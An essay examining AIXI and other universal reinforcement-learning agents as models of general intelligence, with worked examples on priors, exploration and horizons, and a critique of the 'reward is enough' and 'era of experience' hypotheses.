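# The limits of universal reinforcement-learning agents as models of general intelligence

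## What a universal reinforcement-learning agent is

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with learning by trial and error. An agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers usually build such an agent for one family of problems and put some knowledge of that family into its design. A universal reinforcement-learning agent is a mathematical idealisation that begins with no knowledge of its surroundings. It treats every environment that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis, and learns which hypotheses to keep using only its observations and rewards.

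The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, under the name AIξ, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines two existing theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities of its environment's responses. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction covers prediction when those probabilities are unknown. It assigns a starting probability to every sequence of data according to the computer programs that could have produced it. Hutter's 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the full mathematical treatment. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) adds results from the twenty years since and a gentler account of the prerequisite mathematics.

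No computer can run AIXI, which Hutter intended as a theoretical model. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) asks which problems would remain if computing power were unlimited. Perfect chess would be trivial because a machine could search every line of play, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because nobody has stated exactly what the problem is. He offers AIXI as a candidate for that missing statement, one that defines the problem of artificial intelligence and includes a formal solution.

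### The interaction loop

The agent and its environment take turns. At step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the movement of a limb as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. Rewards can be very sparse. In chess, the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 at every other step. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far.

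A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. An environment, written ν, is what the agent interacts with. For every history and new action, it gives the probability of each percept. Examples of environments include a chess opponent and a room with a teacher in it.

This class is much wider than the one that reinforcement learning usually deals with. The usual methods work when the environment has a small set of states, or when the programmer has found a way to make it small, so that the agent meets the same states repeatedly and can learn what works in each. Hutter takes the entire history as the state, and since histories only grow, no state ever occurs twice. The agent also can't try everything. At the sizes Hutter has in mind, one action and percept together take about 2^16 bits, which allows about 2^65,536 possible pairs, while the agent's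 whole life lasts about 2^32 steps, or four billion. The agent must therefore infer what it knows about a new situation from regularities in earlier ones.

The agent's goal is total reward, and a total needs some rule for weighing near rewards against distant ones. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play very bad chess, as Hutter remarks, because the reward comes at the end of the game. One option is to fix a lifetime of m steps and add up everything until then. The other is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward by a factor of γ for every step of delay. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define the return from step t as

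Rₜ = (1 − γ) · (rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …)

where the factor 1 − γ keeps the return between 0 and 1 as long as every reward lies in that range. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, written V(π, ν), is the return that the policy can expect there.

The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent looks. As a rule of thumb, this effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Kim and Lee define it more strictly, as the number of steps after which all remaining rewards together can change the return by no more than a chosen amount η. For γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, that is 459 steps.

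If the agent knew its environment, it could calculate the best action by working backwards through the tree of possible futures from the last step that matters. At each step, it would average future reward over the possible percepts, weighted by their probabilities, and choose the action with the highest average. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax. Hutter himself says this part is unremarkable. The hard case is when the agent does not know its environment.

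### Programs as hypotheses

For that case the agent needs a list of everything that its environment could be, and a starting probability for each entry.

The list of possible environments is a list of programs. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, and a universal Turing machine is one that can run any program. Once one such machine, U, is chosen as the reference language, a deterministic environment is a program for U that reads the agent's actions one at a time and writes a percept after each. A very short program gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, whatever the agent does. A longer one contains the rules of chess and a competent opponent, and a vastly longer one might simulate a town. The same programs also cover environments that involve chance, because a noisy environment is a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

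In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, assume that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. If they are right, the list of environments includes every one that could physically exist, even those that contain people. They describe the assumption as widely accepted but not undisputed, and mention Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no machine could compute.

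The length of the programs supplies the starting probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U produce x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of one million ones is simple because a few instructions print it, while a string of a million coin flips is almost certainly complex because no description of it is much shorter than the string itself. The complexity of an environment ν, written K(ν), is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes how ν responds. Solomonoff's universal prior, in the form that Hutter's theory uses, gives each environment the weight 2^(−K(ν)). Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

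Coin flips explain why the weights are powers of two. Suppose someone writes a program for U by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The flips produce any particular n-bit program with probability 2^(−n), so a short program is more likely than a long one. Solomonoff defined the prior probability of a string as the probability that a random program of this kind produces output beginning with that string. No valid program is allowed to be the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights 2^(−K) sum to at most 1. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that, for sequence prediction, the coin-flip definition and the definition by K agree up to a constant factor.

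Hutter connects this weighting to two old maxims. Every computable hypothesis starts with a weight above zero, in keeping with Epicurus's teaching that one should discard no hypothesis that fits the evidence. The simplest hypothesis gets the largest weight, which reflects Ockham's preference for the simplest explanation.

All of these lengths depend on the machine U, since a task that takes three instructions in one programming language may take three hundred in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Take two universal machines, U and V, and write an interpreter for V in the language of U. Say that it takes c bits. Every program for V now runs on U with the interpreter in front of it, so that

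K(x) on U ≤ K(x) on V + c

for every object x, and c is the same for all of them. An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality with a constant of its own. The two measures of complexity can therefore never drift apart by more than a fixed number of bits. For very complex objects a fixed number of bits hardly counts, and Hutter accordingly calls K nearly independent of the choice of U.

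The theorem is less reassuring for prior weights, because a constant added to the exponent multiplies the weight. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, the theorem allows an environment's starting weights under two machines to differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Genewein and colleagues report that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but concede that it may matter in practice.

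### AIXI

AIXI is what results when the agent plans by expectimax and uses the universal prior in place of the knowledge it lacks. Write ξ for the mixture of all computable environments, each with its weight:

ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν, summed over all computable environments ν

To find the probability that ξ gives to a sequence of percepts, given a sequence of actions, take the probability that each ν gives to it, multiply by the weight of ν, and add up the results. The mixture ξ is then an environment like any other, and every policy has a value in it. AIXI is the policy with the highest value:

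AIXI = the π that maximises V(π, ξ)

Strictly, the sum runs over a slightly larger class than the computable environments, called the "lower-semicomputable semimeasures". "Lower-semicomputable" means that a program can approximate the probabilities ever more closely from below, but there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is. "Semimeasure" means that the probabilities may add up to less than 1, as happens when a simulation gets stuck and returns no further percept.

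Under this definition, the agent repeats a cycle of updating and planning. After each percept, it updates the weight of every environment by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old weight by the probability that the environment assigned to that percept. A deterministic program that would have produced a different percept permanently loses all its weight. The agent then uses the new weights to search the tree of possible futures up to its horizon, taking into account at every branching point what it would have learned by then. Finally, it carries out the first action of the best plan.

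In Hutter's definition, a finite set of actions, a finite set of percepts, a reference machine U, and either a lifetime or a discount determine every action AIXI takes, apart from ties. Hutter held in 2003 that, of these choices, only the horizon (the lifetime or discount) had more than a trivial effect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines AIXI more loosely. It allows any universal prior whose values a program can approximate from below, which makes AIXI a family of agents, one for each prior.

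The agent starts with no facts about the world it will meet. It has no concept of space or objects, and it does not know the rules of any game it is given or what its own actions do. It learns about its goal only through the reward. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and describes it as an extreme case of a newborn animal, with a universal capacity to learn and plan but essentially no knowledge of our world. It would have to learn to see, speak and move its limbs from scratch. He adds that it would run out of battery without a teacher in its early days.

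AIXI is optimal in the sense that no policy earns more reward on average over all computable environments with these weights. The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence is this same weighted average. In any one environment, though, another policy may well do better, as Genewein and colleagues point out. Since no program can compute K, AIXI is a definition that a real program could at best approximate.

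### A worked example

The behaviour of such an agent is easiest to see with only two hypotheses, one a 3-bit program and the other a 5-bit program. Their weights are 2^(−3) = 1/8 and 2^(−5) = 1/32, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has two actions, A and B.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit program | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5-bit program | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

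With one step left, A gives a reward of 0.5 for certain. B gives an average reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent takes A.

With ten steps left, taking A every time gives a total reward of 5.0. If the agent tries B first, it receives nothing with probability 0.8. That rules out the 5-bit program, so the agent goes back to A for the remaining nine steps and collects 4.5. With probability 0.2 it receives 1, which rules out the 3-bit program, so the agent stays with B and collects 10 in all. The expected total is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6, so the agent tries B, although B will most likely give no reward.

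This calculation has no rule for exploration. Designers of practical agents often add a bonus for novelty, which makes the agent seek out new percepts whether or not they are useful. AIXI tests an uncertain action only when the information is likely to raise later reward, and it stops once it is sufficiently sure.

By the same arithmetic, with n steps left, trying B is worth 0.6n − 0.4 and staying with A is worth 0.5n, so the agent tests B only when more than four steps remain. In general, with these rewards, if the higher-reward program is d bits longer (here d is 5 − 3 = 2), the agent tests it only when more than 2^d steps remain. A difference of 10 bits requires more than 1,024 steps, and a difference of 30 bits requires more than a billion. With discounting, the same threshold applies to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so a patient agent will test complex possibilities that an impatient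 one never tries.

The agent's choice also depends on the reference machine. If another machine gave these programs lengths of 5 and 3 bits instead of 3 and 5, the weights would swap, and the agent would choose B even with a single step left. If B then gave no reward, an agent with more steps left would lose half a unit of reward and return to A. The loss is small because B does no lasting harm in this example.

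The real AIXI never narrows its hypotheses to one. After a failed trial of B, the history still fits a longer program in which B gives no reward the first time and a reward of 1 every time after that, and another in which the rewards start on the third attempt. Infinitely many such programs fit any history, but their low weights keep the agent from testing them all.

### Feasible experience and adequacy as a model

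It is easy to confuse two questions about universal agents. The first is whether such an agent could learn a complex skill from nothing in few enough steps that a learner could live through them. The second is whether AIXI is a good model of general problem solving.

In his main claim in 2003, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no program could learn significantly faster, measured in interaction cycles. Even if he was right, this only compares AIXI with other learners and doesn't establish how long any of them takes to learn. The fastest possible learner might still need longer than the age of the universe to learn to cook. Estimating the time needed requires bounds on the number of steps or results from trained agents, and the answer may differ greatly between environments.

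Whether AIXI is an adequate model of general intelligence depends on its idealisations. It has unlimited time to compute, weighs every possible program, and stands outside the environment it reasons about. A critic has to show that one of these idealisations removes something essential to intelligence, while a defender can reply that every theory of an ideal leaves out practical constraints. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI with thermodynamics, which explains engines without specifying how to build one.

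Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone could believe that no agent will ever learn chemistry from a blank start in a human lifetime and still accept AIXI as the right definition of the ideal. If engineers built an agent that did learn quickly from nothing, they would have answered the question about experience, but not whether the agent's intelligence consists in maximising reward under a prior over all programs.

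## The view that AIXI marks the upper limit of intelligence

In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) describes universal agents such as AIXI as a provable upper bound on the performance of any general-purpose agent that a computer could run. Hutter and several co-authors have defended versions of this claim since the early 2000s.

Defenders of this view start from Hutter's 2003 claim that nearly every known facet of intelligence amounts to pursuing a goal, and that a goal can be expressed as a quantity to maximise. If he is right, prediction, game playing and engineering design do not need separate theories. Each is a type of environment, and an agent that does as well as possible across all environments would cover all three.

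### Rewriting other problems as reinforcement learning

Hutter tried the premise out on four kinds of problem for which researchers usually have separate methods.

| Problem | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence prediction | a guess at the next bit | none needed | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Strategic game | a move | the opponent's reply | +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game |
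| Function minimisation | an input y | the output f(y) | −f(y) |
| Supervised learning | a label | an object, with or without its label | 1 if the label is right, 0 if wrong |

In each case he first assumes that the agent knows the probabilities of its environment's responses, and checks that maximising reward then solves the original problem. He then replaces these probabilities with the universal mixture ξ, which turns the agent into AIXI, and asks what he can still expect from it.

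**Function minimisation** is the search for an input that makes some quantity as small as possible. Hutter's examples include finding the cheapest way to produce a car and finding a molecule that tastes as much like strawberry as possible. He illustrates it with a much smaller case, an unknown function f that has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and gives an output of 1, 2, 3 or 4 for each. The agent considers the 16 possible functions equally likely.

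In the reinforcement-learning version of this problem, each of the agent's actions is an input y to the function f. The environment returns f(y) as the observation and −f(y) as the reward, so smaller outputs give higher rewards. Maximising total reward over the agent's lifetime therefore minimises the sum of the outputs.

Suppose the agent tries 0 and learns that f(0) = 2. If it maximizes only its next reward, it will keep choosing 0 forever, even if f(1) = 1, because it expects a reward of −2 from 0 and −2.5, the average over the four possible outputs, from 1. Hutter uses this failure to show that the agent has to plan ahead.

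With n guesses left, staying with input 0 earns −2n. Trying input 1 earns an expected −2.5 on that guess. With probability 1/4 its output is 1 and the agent keeps using it. Otherwise the agent can return to input 0, whose output is 2, so later guesses earn −1.75 on average. The expected total is −2.5 − 1.75(n − 1), which is better than −2n when n is greater than 3. An agent that maximises expected total reward therefore tries the second input if it has at least four guesses left.

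The last step replaces the 16 equally likely functions with all computable functions, weighted by the length of their programs. Hutter proved that the resulting minimiser will eventually try every input if there are finitely many inputs and its horizon is long enough. He had no rigorous result on how good its guesses would be before then.

Anyone making this translation has to choose the reward. Legg, who maximizes the function instead of minimizing it, rewards the agent with the best value it has found *so far*, so that it loses nothing by exploring after a good find. His agent and Hutter's would behave differently on the same function. Hutter also concedes that the translation is useless for some problems. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of towns, the function is already known and the difficulty is the computing time. AIXI doesn't help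 with that, because it can't be computed at all.

The known guarantees for **sequence prediction** become weaker when the problem is translated for AIXI, even though it looks like the easiest of the four. The agent's guesses don't affect the sequence, and it never needs to plan. When Solomonoff's predictor faces a sequence of complexity K, its number of errors grows roughly in proportion to K. For AIXI, even in a version that looks only one step ahead, Hutter could prove only a limit of about 2^K. At 20 bits, the first bound is in the tens and the second is in the millions, up to a constant factor. Hutter strongly suspected that the better bound also held for AIXI, but in 2012 he still had only weak results to report.

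In strategic games, the opponent is part of the environment. An agent that knew the rules and faced a perfect opponent would play minimax, choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad. AIXI doesn't know the rules, so Hutter expects it to begin with illegal moves, each of which loses the game at once, and to learn the rules of movement quickly as a result. It would then learn which positions lose and try to delay its defeats, until it won a game by luck or guessed from the symmetry of the rules that checkmating the opponent is rewarded. From then on, he writes, it would beat all grandmasters. He argues this informally and doesn't estimate how many games it would take, and he allows that a complex game might take unrealistically many unless a teacher rewards good moves along the way.

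**Supervised learning** is the most surprising case, because AIXI has no procedure for it. A teacher presents labelled examples, as when an adult points at a tree and names it, and sometimes presents an object without its label and waits for an answer. Hutter argues that AIXI would learn to exploit the examples. They arrive as observations, and a short program that predicts them well has to contain the rule linking objects to labels. AIXI therefore learns the rule from the examples, however complex it is. It needs the rewards only to learn to answer when the label is missing, which takes a short program whatever the rule is. Without the examples, AIXI would have to learn the whole rule from the rewards, which provide at most one bit per step, and far less early on, when nearly every answer is wrong.

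### Legg–Hutter intelligence

In 2003 Hutter had a ranking of policies. One policy is at least as intelligent as another if, after every possible history, its expected reward under ξ is at least as high. AIXI comes out on top. Legg turned this around. If AIXI really is the optimally intelligent agent, he reasoned, its theory ought to yield a way of measuring every other agent. He also collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and drew from them an informal one: an agent's ability to perform well in a large range of environments. The Legg–Hutter measure puts this into a formula. The intelligence of a policy π is

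Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν

The value V(π, ν) measures how well agent π performs in environment ν, and the sum covers the range of environments, each weighted by the universal prior. If a program plays perfect chess and does nothing else, its chess adds little to its score because the environments where chess matters have little weight.

The proof that AIXI has the highest possible score takes a few lines. The mixture ξ is a weighted sum of environments, so a policy's value in ξ is the same weighted sum of its values in each of them:

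V(π, ξ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν) = Υ(π)

AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest V(π, ξ). It therefore has the highest Υ, as long as the measure and the agent use the same reference machine, discount and class of environments.

The proof is short because the definition of the agent contains the measure, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that Υ measures intelligence. In 2003, Hutter wrote that proving his ranking reliably orders agents by intelligence would establish AIXI's optimality. He said he firmly believed in the ranking, but he did not have that proof.

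He also defended optimality by construction by comparing AIXI's problem to a row of slot machines, each paying out with an unknown probability. A standard solution assumes that all probabilities are equally likely at the start and then maximises expected winnings. Statisticians widely call that solution optimal, although it is optimal only relative to the assumption. AIXI is optimal in the same sense, with a prior of 2^(−K) in place of equal likelihood. The analogy seems fair to me as far as it goes, but it makes the whole dispute about which prior to use.

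### Best on average

An agent can do well on average across environments and still fail completely in one of them. Hutter illustrates this with two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1, and the other to "hell", where every reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven is action 1 in environment A and action 0 in environment B.

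Suppose that A and B are the only two hypotheses and that A's program is one bit shorter, so A has twice the weight of B. The agent with the best weighted average chooses action 1, which earns 2/3 of the maximum on average, against 1/3 for a policy that chooses action 0. But if the true environment is B, action 1 leads to hell, a state from which the agent can never reach good rewards, whatever it learns later. The policy that chooses action 0, which is less intelligent by this measure, receives the maximum reward. Hutter concludes that no single policy can come close to the best possible reward in every environment.

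Hutter could prove that AIXI has a weaker property, Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in at least one. The policy that chooses action 0 in the example above is also Pareto optimal, so the property is a rather poor way to tell good agents from bad ones. He treats it as a necessary condition for optimality.

Stronger results are possible where an agent can recover from its mistakes. In some classes of environments, a single policy eventually earns, on average, as much as an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Hutter proved that an agent using a weighted mixture over such a class will do so as well. These classes include classification problems, repeated games and slot machines with unknown odds. Legg sorted common problem classes by whether they have this property, and took the diversity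 of those that do as support for calling AIXI superintelligent. The support is indirect, because the theorem covers an agent whose hypotheses all come from such a class, while AIXI's also include heaven and hell environments, where a mistake can be permanent.

### The 2026 report

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, use AIXI as a reference point for thinking about the future of AI. They define artificial general intelligence as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field, for instance tens of thousands of specialists working for ten years on one problem. They place both on a continuum of Legg–Hutter intelligence, with AIXI at the upper end.

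They use the continuum to reason about superintelligence from two directions, up from current systems and down from the theoretical limit. Extrapolating from current systems alone may mislead, since a superintelligence could be very unlike them. They describe four routes beyond the human level: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI agents, and AI systems that improve AI. They think progress is unlikely to stop near the human level, but leave open how much practical obstacles will slow it. The theory contributes less to that forecast than the continuum might suggest, because nobody can compute where a person or a present-day system falls on it, and they say they do not use the score literally.

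On this view, AIXI should be compared with the procedure that trains a language model, because AIXI is itself a learning algorithm. For a comparison with the trained model, AIXI must first be given the same training data. Even then, a specialised system may outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI must eventually do better as the set grows to include more and more computable tasks.

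Genewein and colleagues also call AIXI an upper bound on data efficiency. This claim rests on a guarantee from Solomonoff's theory that no other prediction method makes fewer errors, averaged over all computable environments. The guarantee applies to AIXI's predictions of its percepts, and good predictions do not ensure good actions. Hutter pointed out in 2003 that AIXI's predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, but choosing well also requires accurate predictions for the actions it does not take, and it may learn nothing about those.

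The 2026 report's comparison of AIXI with thermodynamics fits because both theories state limits without providing a design. But engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate the maximum efficiency of an engine running between two given temperatures, then measure how far a real engine falls short. No one can do the same for an agent, because AIXI's score is incomputable.

The co-authors list AIXI's incomputability as a fundamental problem. Some algorithms come closer to AIXI as they receive more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. AIXI also cannot consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because its hypotheses are programs and no program computes AIXI. The co-authors credit *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with extending the theory to address this.

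They also concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that must be useful in this one. One could restrict the sum to tasks of human interest, but a hard restriction would invalidate many of the optimality guarantees, and any restriction adds strong, perhaps unstated, assumptions about the world. A less drastic option is to choose a reference machine on which the relevant environments have short programs. This works only because the weights, and therefore every agent's score, depend on the machine.

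### Definition, bound and guide

Admirers of AIXI make three different claims: that it defines intelligence, that it sets an upper limit on intelligence, and that it can guide people trying to build intelligent machines.

Hutter is the chief defender of AIXI as a definition of intelligence. In 2012 he answered the objection that intelligence is too messy for a formula by arguing that simple rules often have complex results. For example, repeating the step z → z² + c produces an endlessly detailed fractal, and complex chemistry emerges from a compact physical theory. He grants that *human* intelligence is probably messy and claims only to have captured ideal rational behaviour. AIXI's formula includes learning and planning, but logical reasoning and creativity would have to emerge because they increase the agent's reward. He admits that most of these expectations have not been proved.

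In the same article he called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, using the quotation marks himself, but added that it is more a theory or a formal definition than an algorithm. He also claimed that AIXI could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent, and that the theory was the first to be both free of contradictions and complete, with no gaps for others to fill. Fourteen years later, he and his co-authors call the framework the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit. They describe an active field with open problems and mention rival frameworks that its limitations have prompted. They think AIXI settles less than he had claimed, although its definition is essentially the same.

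Legg claimed in 2008 that AIXI is the upper limit of intelligence, and the 2026 report repeats the claim. Whether it is true depends on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is defined as Υ, the claim is a theorem. Someone who thinks that intelligence consists partly in doing well with little computation can accept the theorem and still deny that AIXI is the upper limit of intelligence.

Hutter has been the most hopeful about AIXI as a guide, calling it a gold standard for practical programs to aim for in 2012. Legg was more reserved in 2008, writing that the theory had served mainly as a tool for studying superintelligence mathematically, and that attempts to derive practical methods from it had produced a mere shadow of the original. The 2026 report finds some support in the theory for training large predictive models and adding planning on top, but calls these arguments incomplete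 and inconclusive. It also acknowledges that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, and that engineers may build a superintelligence before anyone has connected the theory to practice.

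## The view that reward and experience are enough

Researchers who do not use a universal prior also defend Hutter's premise that intelligence amounts to pursuing reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward in some environment. All four authors worked at DeepMind, and two of them, David Silver and Richard Sutton, have since founded companies to build agents that learn from their own experience.

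### One reward, many abilities

They define intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals. The first premise of their argument is that a total reward can express a wide variety of goals, including vague ones, since a person can reward whatever they turn out to like. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) dispute that a single number is sufficient.

The second premise is that in a rich environment even a simple goal requires many abilities. A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember those places, and mislead other squirrels about them. If the most rewarding behaviour in the squirrel's world requires perception, planning, memory and bluffing, a squirrel that maximises its reward must have all four.

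Silver and colleagues claim that an agent maximising reward will develop abilities that nobody rewards directly. This goes further than the observation that a designer can produce almost any behaviour, such as naming objects correctly, by rewarding it. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may need to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new tools and build a corporation. They infer that general intelligence may depend little on which reward the agent pursues.

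They then go through abilities that researchers usually define by separate goals:

- **Perception.** The usual goal is to label images with as few errors as possible. For an animal, the cost of mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether it is walking or swimming. Looking also takes time and energy, and sometimes the best way to perceive is to act, as when an animal hits a nut with a rock to see if it breaks.
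- **Social skill.** Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. To a reward-maximising agent, other agents are part of the environment, and it can exploit their mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random breaks even against everyone. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always playing paper wins 1/2 of the rounds and loses 1/4. If the opponent adapts, the agent has to become unpredictable again.
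- **Language.** An agent that understands a warning avoids harm, and one that can negotiate gets more food. Silver and colleagues accept that predicting text has brought great progress, but they doubt that any collection of text covers what people would need to say to control a new disease.
- **Generalisation.** Researchers often test whether a system can transfer what it learned on one task to another. A fruit-eating animal has no separate tasks. It may meet a new tree every day, and it has to use what it learned from earlier trees.

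General intelligence is the last ability on Silver and colleagues' list. The Legg–Hutter measure covers all computable environments, while they need only one, provided that it is as rich as the natural world. They therefore don't have to choose a reference machine to weight the environments, but they also have no score for comparing agents in different environments. They accept that different environments may produce forms of intelligence that nobody can rank.

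The step from reward to abilities is almost a matter of logic, but it applies only to behaviour that maximises reward, and which behaviour does so depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the pebble collector gathers 100 pebbles a day by hand, but could spend 1,000 days building a quarry that would then yield 1,000 a day. With a daily discount factor γ, gathering by hand is worth 100/(1 − γ) and the quarry is worth γ^1000 × 1,000/(1 − γ). The quarry is better only if γ^1000 exceeds 0.1, which requires an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of more than about 435 days. An agent with a horizon of 100 days would never build the quarry, because gathering by hand gives it more discounted reward. "Reward is enough" suggests that intelligence may be robust to the choice of reward, which may well be true, but intelligence still depends on the choice of horizon.

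### The missing estimate of learning time

An agent with a long enough horizon still has to discover that quarries are possible. Herbert Roitblat complained in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the paper offers no specific evidence and is "so vague as to be almost meaningless". Slides for a reinforcement-learning course at McGill University describe it as a thought experiment, which seems fairer. It makes it plausible that reward could suffice in principle, but does not show that any agent could find the rewarding behaviour in a feasible number of steps.

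Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning how little experience an agent needs to learn. They acknowledge that the speed of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into the agent, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They conjecture, however, that powerful learning agents in complex environments will become intelligent in practice. Their evidence is AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself, along with agents that learned Atari games and robotic grasping. They describe all of these settings as far narrower than the environments that animals face.

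They have more to say about a narrower worry, that a reward signal contains too little information to learn from. An agent can also learn from its observations, by building a model that predicts them or by watching others, as a baby watches its mother. It can even extract more from the reward itself, by estimating the future reward V(s) from each situation s and correcting earlier estimates with later ones:

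V(s) ← V(s) + α · (r + γ·V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the reward received in moving from s to the next situation s′, and the step size α sets how large each correction is. Suppose a chess program values its position at 0.5, then loses its queen and values the new position at 0.1. With no reward yet, γ = 1 and α = 0.1, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 0.46, learning from the mistake before the game ends.

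This explains how an agent could learn faster than its rewards alone would suggest, but not how fast. "Reward Is Enough" responds to the general difficulty by arguing that researchers who simplify the problem to make learning efficient may be avoiding challenges that any broadly intelligent agent has to face, and that its authors prefer to face them. That is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't answer the objection.

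Their hypothesis does, however, allow an agent to start with prior knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions, so a reward-maximising gazelle needs innate knowledge, which evolution supplies. Designers could supply it to artificial agents. Silver and colleagues expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer and lives longer, because nobody can build in everything an agent might need. Someone could therefore accept "reward is enough" as a claim about the objective and still think that an agent with no prior knowledge would learn far too slowly.

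### The ceiling on human data

By 2025, large language models trained on human text could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) acknowledged that agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulators had achieved nothing so general. But they argued that imitation can take a model only so far, because human data doesn't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They also believed that AI companies had used up, or would soon use up, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model.

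Reinforcement learning still limits an agent to what people recognise as good if they supply the rewards by judging its proposals in advance. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it will mark down a good recipe that looks wrong, and the agent will learn to avoid it. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, the agent can learn that the recipe is good. Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward "grounded", because it measures a consequence of the action. Their other examples include exam results, heart rate and the strength of a new material.

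They make the same point about reasoning. An agent trained to imitate human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by experimenting, and an agent limited to their writings could not have done so.

They argue that experience has no such ceiling, because a stronger agent generates better data. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs.

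AlphaProof is good evidence that an agent can go beyond the human examples it starts from, but weaker evidence that an agent can do without them, since it had 100,000. It could also gather experience quickly, because a computer checks proofs. An agent that ran one physical experiment a day would need about 270,000 years to run 100 million. Silver and Sutton describe this limit as a possible safety benefit. Drug trials can't be completed overnight, so the pace of the real world may slow an AI system's improvement of itself. The limit is also a reason to doubt that experience will be plentiful wherever it is needed.

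"Welcome to the Era of Experience" describes agents that would act and learn in one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, and would plan with a learned model of what their actions do. That stream would still include people, just as a dog learns entirely from experience although much of its experience is of people. Silver and Sutton also suggest that users could steer an agent by adjusting which grounded signals count as reward, so that a small amount of human data would guide a large amount of learning.

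### The big world hypothesis

The big world hypothesis, which Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed set out in a 2024 paper, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. They see this as a reason for an agent to keep learning for its whole life. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton calls the hypothesis obvious, because the world contains many other agents. No agent can therefore hold an accurate model of the whole world. It has to use a rough approximation that fits the part it is in, and revise it when it moves to another.

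A small example shows why limited capacity changes the best way to learn. An agent has to predict a number that alternates between 0 and 1, starting at 0 and switching every 1,000 steps, and it can store only its current guess. The best fixed guess is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every step. If the agent instead moves its guess a tenth of the way towards each new number, its error starts at about 1 after each switch and shrinks by a tenth per step. Its squared errors then add up to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, over the next 1,000 steps. The average is about 0.005, nearly 50 times smaller than with the fixed guess, but the agent has to keep adjusting its guess to achieve this.

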